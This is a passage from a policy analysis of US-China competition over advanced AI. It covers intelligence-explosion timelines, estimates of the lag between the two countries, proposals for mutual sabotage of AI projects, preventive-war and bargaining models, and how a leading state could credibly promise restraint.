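If the time between AI generations is fixed, capability can't become infinite in a finite time, however much each generation improves. But if the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many doublings take only four years. Ord thinks generation times can't fall to zero, since even fast AI has to wait for training runs and new chips. He expects growth rates to rise as AI takes over the research, then fast exponential growth once generation times can't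 get any shorter, and finally a plateau.

This makes infinite growth less likely, but it doesn't make the lead any safer for the target. Ord lists a widening gap with a rival a few months behind among the dangers of AI that improves itself, because it raises the chance that the winner takes everything. In one of his examples, AI research runs only ten times as fast. If the leader reached that speed 6.5 months before the target, it would make 65 months of progress at the old pace, more than five years' worth, before the target got there.

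Once the leader's progress plateaus, the target can close the gap if it has survived as an independent state and still has the chips and the knowledge. How long the leader's advantage lasts therefore depends partly on where the limits to progress lie. Ord stressed that small errors in today's rough measurements could change the forecast completely, so nobody can calculate this from current data.

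The source of the acceleration would also affect who benefits. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill distinguished an explosion driven by better software alone from slower ones that also involve better chip technology and, in the broadest case, more chip production. They expected a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country, and one that included chip production to spread it across many countries and industries. A software explosion would favour whoever has the best models and the most chips installed, currently the United States. One that depended on building factories and power stations could suit China much better.

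### What Chinese leaders may believe

There is little public evidence of what China's leaders expect. China's 2017 national AI plan set the goal of leading the world by 2030, but goals are weak evidence of expectations. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an October report in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record.

A percentage like this can mislead. Heffernan cites a gap of 2.7% in March 2026 from a ranking based on people's preferences between chatbot answers, where the top American model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese one 1,464. On the usual scale for such rankings, a 39-point lead means people prefer the American model's answers about 56% of the time. The scale has no natural zero, so adding 1,000 points to every model would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing any of the models. China Daily's figure has the same problem if it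 comes from this type of ranking.

Newspaper reports may also not reflect what Beijing believes, because it has a motive to tell foreigners that export controls are failing. Its conduct is a little more informative. According to El Financiero, neither Beijing nor the Trump administration appeared willing to slow AI development. This would fit a government that believes it is catching up, but also one that fears falling further behind.

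China's leaders may know things that foreign analysts don't, such as how many restricted chips their companies hold and how good their unreleased models are. They may also get flattering reports from companies that depend on the state's goodwill. If capability were expected to double every four months, an official in Beijing who accepted DeepSeek's estimate of a two-month lag would think the United States was ahead by a factor of 1.4. An American official who accepted CAISI's estimate of eight months would put the factor at 4.

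Their views of an intelligence explosion could differ even more. American AI companies discuss one openly, but it is unclear whether Xi Jinping and his closest colleagues expect anything like it. If they don't, they might see a six-month lag as a normal gap between competitors and think they have years to close it. An American government that expected an explosion within two years would then be giving a 60-day ultimatum to leaders who saw no reason to hurry.

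## Would a rival wait, concede or attack? What analysts of AI competition argue

Most analysts of competition over advanced AI assume that a government would notice its rival pulling ahead, but they disagree about what it would do next. Some expect it to sabotage or attack the leading programme, while others expect it to copy what it can and rely on its nuclear weapons. These analysts argue mainly from theory and analogy, and few quantify their claims.

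Analysts of AI competition usually write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, which would far surpass people at nearly all of them.

### The proposal to prevent a race by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang forecast that great powers would not let a rival develop superintelligence alone. They expect these powers to launch cyberattacks on the rival's data centres, or even bomb the computing and energy infrastructure used to train the most advanced models. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. They think it is the default and that governments should try to make it more stable.

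In this proposal, the state that is behind makes the demand, which reverses the roles in the 60-day example. China, for instance, would threaten to sabotage American AI projects unless the United States slowed down. Because those projects are already running, the threat would be compellence, and Washington would have to choose between conceding, stalling and escalating.

Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an article for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three claims and gives each a rough probability. He thinks it about 70% likely that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops artificial superintelligence (ASI). If China does expect this, he thinks it about 60% likely that China will attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months. If that happens, he thinks it about 60%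 likely that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying these figures gives a chance of about 25% that sabotage, or the threat of it, would hold back American AI. They also imply a 17% chance that China delays American AI and the United States does not back down. This second outcome need not mean war, since American companies might continue working in hardened underground sites. Delaney treats the claims as largely independent, but he notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected a fierce response, so the combined figures could be wrong even if each estimate were sound.

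Delaney argues that China would probably follow American progress closely, because American companies are unlikely to keep its spies out. But he reports that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Even a spy who could describe a new model exactly might be unable to predict how it would change the balance of power.

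Delaney arranged the possible attacks by severity:

- cyberattacks on training runs and data centres
- sabotage that nobody can trace, such as paying local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables
- frequent assassinations of leading researchers
- missile strikes on data centres and the power grid
- tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure
- nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would disable electronics across the continental United States

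He thinks China is much less likely to use the methods at the bottom of this list than those at the top. One reason to doubt that China would use any of them is that it has no clear line to defend. A nuclear attack is a single event, but the United States could enlarge its training runs a little at a time, much like the salami tactics in Fearon's model. Delaney replies that deterrence can work without a clear line, since Russian pilots are careful even though they don't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot them down. Early cyberattacks could also show Washington what China won't tolerate while there is still time to negotiate.

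That last argument has a weakness, because an attack can communicate a demand only if the victim knows who did it and why. If a training run fails for no obvious reason, engineers may blame a software fault. China would lower the risk of retaliation by hiding its role, but it would also lose most of the attack's value as a warning.

Delaney gives two reasons the United States might back down. Its public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and a president could say the slowdown was for safety reasons, which would avoid some of the humiliation that makes compellence hard. He also gives two reasons it might not back down. Hawks might win the argument in Washington, and China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing. Delaney presents these as the strongest arguments in the debate, not as his own advocacy. In April 2025 he and Peter Wildeford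 had published an article titled *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

### Why a state might attack before falling too far behind

In another essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applied Fearon's two explanations for war to superintelligence. One is hidden information, which is a problem because satellites can't show which algorithms a data centre is running. The problem would get worse if companies kept their best models for internal use. A well-placed spy would reduce the uncertainty and perhaps the risk of war.

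Delaney considers the commitment problem more serious. He thinks a country that alone developed superintelligence would have a better than even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, and other countries could then no longer punish it for breaking a treaty. A rival that waited would be relying on the leading country's goodwill. Delaney stresses that the rival could tolerate superintelligence itself. If the leading country could guarantee that it would share the wealth and leave others alone, accepting its lead would be much better than risking nuclear war.

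One reader replied that he had studied the question and put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10%, because a rival's nuclear forces are so hard to neutralise. The gap between the two estimates matters because, in the earlier worked example, a 10% chance of catastrophe justified a nuclear war only if the catastrophe would be more than ten times as bad as the war. At 50%, it needed to be only about twice as bad. Another reader expected superintelligence to look like a harmless commercial product whose military uses developed slowly, as those of computers did.

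In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) address people who want the United States to race for superintelligence. For the sake of argument, they accept those people's assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and understand this. China and Russia would then see an American project as a threat to their survival and would have to act before it succeeded. They might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping to contain the war.

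Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of such a war. Its rivals could fail to grasp what superintelligence would mean, but then they wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no reason to race either. It could hide its progress, which would be hard because others can watch its energy use, supply chains and researchers. Or its rivals could believe they had a good enough chance of winning, which would require a race so close that nobody had time for safety.

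Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on borrowed assumptions, and they say that if military gains from AI came gradually, other states could keep pace and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. But they also identify a dilemma that would apply to an ordinary lead. A rival can keep up if it can steal American research, but if security prevents that, it has more reason to attack. If the American government stopped theft, distillation and chip smuggling shortly before demanding a concession, its target could therefore go from expecting to catch up to expecting to fall behind.

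They also cite a 2024 war game by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, in which states that were behind in a race to very advanced AI regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence of how likely war is, because the players had nothing real at stake and the results of such a game depend on what its designers assume AI can do.

### Whether AI could undo nuclear retaliation

James Fearon, whose theory these arguments use, doubts that AI would cause the shift in power they require. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that to escape nuclear retaliation a state would need either a first strike that destroyed virtually all of its rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

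A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. If a rival has 200 separate weapons and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each, it destroys all of them only 13% of the time. Even at 99.9% each, at least one survives 18% of the time. An attacker that slightly overestimated its accuracy would face much worse odds than it thought, since at 98% it would destroy all 200 only about 2% of the time.

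The weakest point in this calculation is its assumption of independence, because a cyberattack on the rival's command system could disable many weapons at once. Fearon thinks the effect would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. The rival could also make such an attack much harder by isolating its systems from outside networks and using printed code tables.

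Fearon suggests that a state facing a near-perfect missile shield could get around it by sending underwater drones into ports or smuggling small nuclear bombs into the other country in advance. He also lists decoys and hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence.

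Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so the side that cares more about the issue can outbid a stronger opponent. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet American wealth and weapons have not persuaded it to give up its nuclear programme. AGI might help a state win marginal territory, but on vital matters a nuclear-armed target could respond to any threat by raising the risk of nuclear war.

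This gives the leader in the 60-day example little leverage if the target regards its AI programme as vital. But if Fearon is right, the target's survival doesn't depend on keeping up, so it has less reason to regard the programme as vital. It might then treat the training run as an important industrial project and give it up in exchange for something. The leader would also have less reason to demand an end to the run, because the target's AI would not threaten the leader's survival either.

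Fearon concedes that AI could weaken existing nuclear forces and that the steps states took to restore them could be dangerous. Some of his remedies, such as hiding bombs in a rival's country, are alarming. If AI capability doubled every few months, a state might also need new submarines or launch procedures sooner than it could build or adopt them. Fearon's argument is therefore stronger for a state that has already spread out and protected its forces than for one that would have to do so in a hurry.

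Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that people wondering whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against certainty, but it doesn't support any particular forecast. Fearon answers that analysts can no longer compare policies if they are free to imagine any ability that physics allows. He admits he would have no remedy for an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders.

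#### Beliefs about AI may matter more than its abilities

Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, argues in the same collection that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on what it can do. Even if no AI could disarm a nuclear power, a government might attack because it feared that one could. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state might feel overwhelming pressure to strike if it believed, even on incomplete information, that a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

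Mueller therefore advises a state that is ahead not to oversell the military power of AGI when its rival is insecure. He doubts that the US government could control the message, because companies have strong reasons to promise investors revolutionary results. A leading state about to issue an ultimatum would be similarly tempted to advertise how far ahead it is. This could make its threat more frightening, but it would also give the target more reason to attack early.

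Beliefs still depend partly on facts. Admirals who know that an enemy has never found their submarines have some basis for reassuring their government. The danger seems greatest where neither side can test its fears, as with secret cyberweapons or an unreleased model.

### Why leaders might not go to war

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, assumed for the sake of analysis that rapid progress towards AGI would continue and considered three ways it might lead to preventive war. They judged the probability low in absolute terms, but concluded that a state would be more likely to start such a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

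The state in front may also have reason to attack. A state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast, while one that already has AGI knows more about what it would lose if others caught up, and might expect its new weapons to keep its own losses low. Once other countries begin to catch up, the monopolist becomes the declining state in the theory of preventive war. In the 60-day example, a target that is closing the gap may therefore have more reason to fear an attack than the leader does.

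Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that states would fight. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because nobody has dealt with it before. An attacker might be unable to eliminate the programme. And they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless.

But they allow that a government might risk nuclear war, as Kennedy did over Cuba, rather than let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's AI was clearly going through an intelligence explosion. They add that much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so an AI race could make a crisis there more likely to become a war.

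That exception covers the situation that worries Delaney, Katzke and Futerman. The two camps therefore disagree more about whether a government would have enough evidence to be frightened than about what it would do if it were. An intelligence explosion, like the epidemics discussed in the previous section, may be hard to recognise early. By the time the evidence was clear, a rival might have little time left to attack successfully.

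Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND collection, expect the major powers to reach important AI milestones at nearly the same time. They think the size and duration of any temporary lead would be uncertain, which would discourage dramatic attempts to exploit it. The published estimates of a four-to-eight-month lag fit this view if AI changes military power over years, but not if the important changes happen within months.

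### Sabotage and economic pressure

A rival that is unwilling to start a war won't necessarily show restraint. Mueller argues that major wars are the easiest attacks to deter because everyone can see how great the losses would be. Smaller attacks may look safer and be easier to hide.

Suppose a government counts a rival's decisive advantage as a loss of 100. Covert sabotage would halve the chance of that advantage, but there is a 20% risk that the rival discovers it and retaliates, causing a loss of 20. An open missile strike would remove the chance completely but carry a 5% risk of nuclear war, a loss of 1,000. The expected loss is 4 from retaliation and 50 from nuclear war. Sabotage is therefore better than doing nothing if the government thinks its rival has more than an 8% chance of gaining the advantage, and an open strike is better than sabotage only if that chance is above 92%.

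The second threshold depends heavily on the estimated risk of nuclear war. If the government put that risk at 1% instead of 5%, it would prefer an open strike once it thought the feared advantage was more than 12% likely. This is why Mueller's emphasis on belief matters. A government could go to war because it exaggerated its rival's AI, or because it underestimated the rival's response, much as Japan underestimated the cost of war in 1941.

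Sabotage is hard to deter. Retaliation requires knowing who was responsible, and a thorough defence would have to cover software, power lines, chip factories and employees. Mueller and his colleagues also point out that a state losing the race might gladly accept the destruction of both sides' data centres, because it would lose less than the leader. A threat to respond in kind could therefore fail, and a threat to respond more harshly might not be credible.

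During an ultimatum, a target could sabotage the leader's projects while publicly studying the leader's demand. In the stalling model, this would raise the chance that the leader loses its advantage before it acts. The sabotage might not need to succeed. Delaney notes that China could claim to have planted hidden code in American models, leaving the United States unsure whether to trust its own AI in military operations. Fearon similarly argues that in cyberwarfare generally, if both sides suspect that an enemy has penetrated their systems, both may be less willing to begin a complicated attack.

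The leader has these options too. It might quietly sabotage the target's training run instead of issuing an ultimatum, which would spare the target the humiliation of conceding publicly. But the target would have no reason to think the sabotage would end once it slowed down.

States can also put pressure on a rival without attacking its AI. Delaney mentions sanctions, export controls and proxy wars. Such measures carry less risk of nuclear war than a missile strike, but they may work slowly, so they suit a government that expects the contest to last for years and would be of little use to one that feared losing its nuclear deterrent within months. Military power is only part of what is at stake. *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, offers a framework for how either country could gain or lose geopolitical influence.

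### Would faster progress be safer?

Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of the RAND collection that the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous. Governments will know that something important is coming but not how far their rivals have got, and the longer this lasts, the more chances they will have to misjudge one another. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development could shorten it, and AGI might then help governments predict how a rival would interpret their actions.

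Her argument assumes enough transparency for governments and companies to see indicators such as test results and the scale of training, even if they can't inspect each other's systems. She recognises that a state might hide its progress to gain an advantage over a more open rival. If both sides raced in secret, faster progress would shorten the uncertain period but leave each side less time to understand what the other had.

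Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous, because competition leads companies and governments to neglect safety and security. He predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. He argues that the Cold War became fairly stable only after decades of diplomacy and strategic thinking, whereas AI could transform the balance of power in weeks or months. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate a conflict before people can understand or stop it.

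Part of this disagreement comes from different timetables. Kreps expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, so on that timetable going faster could shorten a very long period of uncertainty. Brundage expects the equivalent of AGI on computers within about two years of writing, which would leave little uncertain time to cut.

The bargaining models support Kreps's argument only on the problem of hidden information, because knowing the size of a coming shift in power doesn't remove the commitment problem. Delaney also warns that learning more about a rival's AI could make a government more afraid. The models support Brundage's argument more directly, since sudden shifts are harder to compensate for than slow ones.

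### What games about the AI race add

Two RAND studies model the race to AGI as a formal game. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. Exactly one country develops AGI first and receives the larger benefit, while the other gains something from using AGI once it exists. Both have the same information about the benefits and risks.

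The main result is that countries are more likely to speed up when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks of rushing. If the risks are larger, they may still rush, but cooperation becomes more stable. The numbers below are invented to illustrate why. Being first is worth 10 and being second is worth 4. Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of being first, and a country that rushes alone has a 70% chance. If a country that rushed wins, both suffer some harm from its less safe AGI.

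| Harm to each country from a rushed AGI | Best choice if the other is careful | Best choice if the other rushes | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rush | Rush | Both rush, although both would gain from being careful |
| 3 | Be careful | Rush | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| 5 | Be careful | Be careful | Both are careful |

With a harm of 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country earns 6 if both rush and 7 if both are careful, but each does better by rushing whatever the other does. With a harm of 3, the game becomes what Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, in which each country wants to be careful as long as the other is. Their disagreement with people who think a race is inevitable is therefore partly about how dangerous a race would be.

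Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 each if both states hold back and 1 each if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 11% likely to do the same. If mutual restraint were worth only 2.5, that threshold would rise to about 67%. In another of their examples, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance of China building one if it doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, fear of China building one will lead it to build.

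In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) gives the United States and China the option of sabotage. Both choose it, even though mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth. Root finds that adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a first strike each make the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible when he includes growing risks that threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it.

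The finding about repeated rounds fits Tingley's experiment, in which the prospect of further rounds also made players more wasteful. But the results of all these games depend on the payoffs their designers chose. They can show what a government would do if it feared a rival's AGI more than its own rushed AGI, but not whether it has that fear.

### What the arguments imply for the target

A target that expects to catch up has the clearest reason to wait. Mueller suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting the United States reach AGI first and then making better use of it. Attacking American projects would then be counterproductive, because it would destroy the research China hoped to copy. Spying would be more useful. Katzke and Futerman likewise expect a state to avoid war if it thinks it can win the race.

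The fast-follower strategy has limits. Delaney points out that China might not be able to compete with the same models as the United States because it has far less computing power. The strategy also depends on continued access to the leader's research.

Such a target might be more willing to give up a training run than one determined to lead. If it could be sure of using the leader's models, it would lose less by not training its own. But it would have to trust the leader to keep providing them, which would be hard when the leader had just used its advantage to make a threat.

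A target that expects to fall behind has to judge what it would lose. If its officials agree with Fearon, they can tolerate a growing gap while protecting their nuclear forces, and have little reason to give in on anything vital. If they agree with Delaney, they have reason to begin with sabotage and escalate if it fails. Conceding to a one-sided demand looks unattractive in both cases. It would be unnecessary in Fearon's view and would offer no lasting protection in Delaney's, because a leader with a decisive advantage could return with further demands.

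Delaney argues that if China was worried enough about superintelligence to attack American projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown. Katzke and Futerman expect any two states that understand the danger to make the same trade. A leader would therefore have a better chance of success by demanding that both sides pause than by making the 60-day demand that only the target shut down its training run.

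Little of this literature considers a demand with a deadline, and more of it concerns starting wars than conceding. Delaney's estimate of whether the United States would back down comes closest to a study of conceding, but it concerns the state that is ahead rather than the rival. Brundage comes closest to discussing ultimatums. He proposes common safety standards backed by penalties with clearly specified triggers, ranging from losing access to advanced chips to, in extreme cases, military action by a coalition. He distinguishes such military action from a preventive strike because the target would have broken a well-defined rule.

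The leader in the 60-day example has no such rule to cite. Its ultimatum could even supply the clear signal that Delaney thinks a follower lacks. A government unsure whether its rival's gradual progress had become dangerous might become convinced once the rival threatened to disable its data centres. If it had been debating whether to begin sabotage or put its nuclear forces on alert, it would also know from the deadline how many days it had left to decide.

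## Promises that could still bind after the lead has grown

A target that expects a much stronger leader to return next year with larger demands won't comply with a deadline because of a threat alone. It also needs the assurance that Schelling thought compellence requires, that complying now won't lead to further demands.

### Why a stronger threat can fail

As the Iranian example showed, the target's decision depends on the gap between its chance of punishment if it refuses and its chance if it concedes. When punishment is twice as bad as conceding, the target will concede only if that gap exceeds 50 percentage points.

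Suppose the leader hides malicious code in the target's power grid and lets the target find out. The target now thinks punishment is 90% likely if it refuses, up from 60%. But the code will still be there after a concession, so the target thinks punishment is 45% likely even if it concedes, up from zero. Conceding now reduces the risk of punishment by 45 points instead of 60, so a target that would have yielded before the code was planted could now refuse.

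The political scientist Reid Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of his book on coercion, he reviews the pressure on South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran over their nuclear programmes. He finds that doubts about assurance blocked agreement more often than doubts about the threat. He finds the same problem in ransomware. The WannaCry attack of 2017 hit 230,000 computers, but after a week only 300 victims had paid, since they had little reason to think the hackers would restore their files.

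Pauly describes three ways in which a coercing state can fail to reassure its target even when it is sincere. The first is to tie several demands to one punishment. South Africa refused to sign the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s because its leaders thought the sanctions would continue anyway over apartheid. A state leading in AI would have the same problem if it restricted chip exports partly because of Taiwan or human rights, because its rival couldn't get the restrictions lifted just by stopping a training run.

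Even if a state keeps its promise not to punish a rival, someone else may carry out the punishment. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in 2015 only after a US law had defined Congress's role in sanctions relief and Israel had decided against air strikes of its own.

The concession may also reveal information that leads the coercing state to demand more. Fearing this, Saddam Hussein admitted in the 1990s only what he thought inspectors already knew. Washington and London eased Libya's similar fear in 2003 by privately sharing the intelligence they had. The problem looks serious for AI because inspectors who confirmed a shutdown would also learn where the target's data centres are and how it protects them. The leading state could reduce the target's fear by first sharing the intelligence it already has.

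Pauly also argues that Kennedy's pledge not to invade Cuba mattered more to Khrushchev than the missiles in Turkey. On Japan, he cites the scholar Dale Copeland, who found that Roosevelt answered Japanese concessions in late August 1941 with two new conditions, and Washington made ten more demands in November. If Copeland is right, Tokyo had reason to think that no concession would be enough.

None of Pauly's four nuclear cases involved a target that could threaten the United States with nuclear retaliation. He expects much stronger states to have more trouble reassuring their targets, especially if no other power can restrain them.

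### A promise from a state that will be far stronger

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could persuade its rivals that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to "trample" them, meaning to end their existence as independent states. They don't assume AI would bring such an advantage, since a rival's fear of one might be enough to cause a preventive attack.

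Two problems make it hard to believe a leading state's promise to restrain itself after its lead has grown. The power-shift problem is that a penalty that restrains a state today may not restrain it once it is far stronger. A financial penalty that seems enormous now might be trivial to a country whose economy AI has transformed. The type-shift problem is that the state's aims may change. Voters can elect a more aggressive government, and officials who value restraint now may lose interest in it when dominance comes within reach.

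A state can try to show its intentions by accepting a cost. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of costly signal.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that puts its reputation at risk | A dominant state may not care about its reputation |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on research into making AI obey set rules | An aggressive state would also pay, to avoid an early attack |
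| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continued funding for that research | An aggressive state would also pay |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Assets held by a third party | The assets may become trivial as the state grows richer |

The appendices model this as a game. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and the target doesn't know which. The leader accepts a penalty that it will suffer only if it later uses a decisive advantage against the target. The target sees the penalty and decides whether to attack now. If it doesn't attack, the leader gains that advantage and chooses whether to use it.

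Suppose each side loses 20 in a war, the target loses 100 if it is trampled, and an aggressive leader gains 50 from trampling while a restrained one gains nothing. If everyone keeps the peace, each side scores zero. An aggressive leader will then keep its promise if the penalty for breaking it is at least 50, and the target, knowing this, has no reason to attack. Both kinds of leader accept the penalty, because otherwise they would lose 20 in a war. The penalty works by making an aggressive leader behave like a restrained one, even though the target can't infer from a leader's acceptance which kind it is.

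A leader can't prove its restraint by spending money in advance, because an aggressive leader would be willing to make any payment that a restrained one would. A restrained leader would pay up to 20 to avoid the war, while an aggressive leader would pay up to 70 because it would also get its chance to trample the target.

Let p be the chance that a leader that seems restrained today will trample the target once it can. The target loses 100p on average if it doesn't attack and 20 if it does, so it holds back only if p is 20% or less. In general, it holds back only if p is no greater than the loss from war divided by the loss from being trampled. This result assumes that the new government wants dominance badly enough to accept the penalty for breaking the promise. If the penalty exceeded its gain, even an aggressive government would keep the promise.

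### How long the promise has to last

Patell and Guest point out that a rival may expect to catch up eventually, so a promise has to hold only until then. If each American presidential election brings a 10% chance of a government that would break the promise, the chance that one has come to power is 19% after two elections and 27% after three. A rival that tolerates at most a 20% risk can accept the promise if it expects to catch up within eight years, but not if it needs twelve.

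This helps a leader that wants to avoid an attack more than it helps a leader making the 60-day demand. If the target ended its training run, it would delay the date when it could catch up, so the leader's promise would have to last longer just as the target gave up part of its ability to respond. With a pause that had a fixed end date, the target would have to trust the leader for a shorter time.

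The leader also doesn't have to remove every doubt. Suppose a rival sees a 60% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70% chance that the United States would then get one, and a 60% chance that it would then use it for trampling. The combined risk is about 25%, which is over the limit. Measures that cut only the last figure, to 40%, would bring the combined risk down to about 17%. Patell and Guest therefore think restraint is much more practical when rivals are uncertain, as they are likely to be, than when they are sure the United States will gain a decisive advantage and abuse it.

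### Measures available now, and speculative ones

Most of the measures that Patell and Guest think the United States could start soon would slightly increase the consequences of breaking a promise or make the breach easier to see. They include regular diplomacy, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a developer wants its AI to behave.

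Congress could also demand a say before any first strike, though the wording would matter. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week. A strike run by AI could be over in hours and involve no troops, so a law worded that way might not cover it.

Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantees" for steps that would make trampling impossible or nearly so. A country might build only AI systems that lack the dangerous abilities, or that refuse to use them. Developers can't yet make AI refuse reliably, and rivals would need proof that no secret systems existed. Even a harmless-looking research system might invent something the armed forces could turn into a weapon. And because AI helps build its successors, the guarantee would have to hold for each new generation.

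They label three further mechanisms speculative:

- **Escrow.** A third party would hold assets that the leader would forfeit by breaking its promise. The leader could house AI chips in another country and use them remotely, while its host kept the power to seize or destroy them.
- **Active shields.** Weapons would have built-in limits that prevent a first strike, such as a missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace.
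- **Automatic degradation.** A detected first strike would lock or destroy some of the leader's own assets, for example by cutting power to its military data centres.

The power-shift problem affects escrow most clearly. If the chips held abroad are a fifth of the leader's computing power today and its total then grows fivefold, those chips will be only 4% of the total unless the leader keeps sending more. A dominant leader might also retake the chips by force, though it would have to do so at the same moment it attacked the target.

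As a partial precedent for automatic degradation, Patell and Guest cite the 2015 Iran agreement, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to continue the relief. That penalty applied to Iran, the weaker party. The United States faced no comparable penalty when it left in 2018, but a promise by an AI leader would need a penalty for the stronger side. Automatic penalties could also punish a state for a first strike that never happened. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits on its sovereignty today, and they aren't sure it should.

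### Slowing the shift in power

States could also agree to limit the pace of AI development, so that power shifts less in each round of bargaining. In the worked example of preventive war, suppose the target expects its chance of winning to fall from 60% to 30%. The two states can stay at peace if the fall happens in four equal steps, but not in three. If a round lasts three months, a pace limit would have to spread the fall over about a year.

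To keep the target from fighting, the leader would still have to give up 97.5% of the prize in the first round, then 90%, 82.5% and 75%. After that, fighting would be worth nothing to the target, and the leader could keep everything. A slower decline prevents the war, but the target ends up in the same weak position unless it uses the extra time to protect itself.

One advantage of a pace limit over a promise of good behaviour is that the target can check compliance along the way. If the leader cheats in the third month, the target may find out while it still has most of its strength. A promise not to use overwhelming power is really tested only when the target can no longer do anything about a breach.

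The target can't check everything, though. A cap on computing power might not slow an intelligence explosion driven by software, and satellites can't detect software progress. Patell and Guest discuss chips with built-in limits that could enforce restrictions on AI, but the designers of such chips think the technology may take several years to develop.

A limit could help just by slowing progress, because when capability doubles more slowly, a target that is the same number of months behind is at a smaller disadvantage.

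### Giving the target less to lose

The leader could also make a broken promise less disastrous for the target. In the game above, suppose the target can protect its nuclear forces well enough that it would lose 40 instead of 100 if the leader tried to dominate it. The target would then tolerate a 50% chance of a broken promise instead of 20%.

The RAND analyst Michael Mazarr builds a strategy on this idea in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He proposes it as an alternative to the doctrine of mutual sabotage, whose threats he finds hard to believe because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without nuclear weapons. Under his strategy, the two countries would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and the United States would be open about how it meant to use new capabilities. The United States would also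 watch foreign AI closely, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its infrastructure and society harder to disrupt.

Mazarr says that promises alone would not be enough because the two countries trust each other so little. He puts more weight on "guaranteed retaliation", which he thinks kept the peace in the Cold War. He is confident in this because he expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and over many steps, with no single moment when one country could seize control. He reads most reports on Chinese officials as showing that they also expect a gradual contest. If he is wrong about the speed, a country might not have time to restore a deterrent that its rival had weakened.

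Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a similar case, also for RAND, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Under their strategy, the United States would strengthen its AI industry against attack and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the AI race or slow it. The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many options open as possible.

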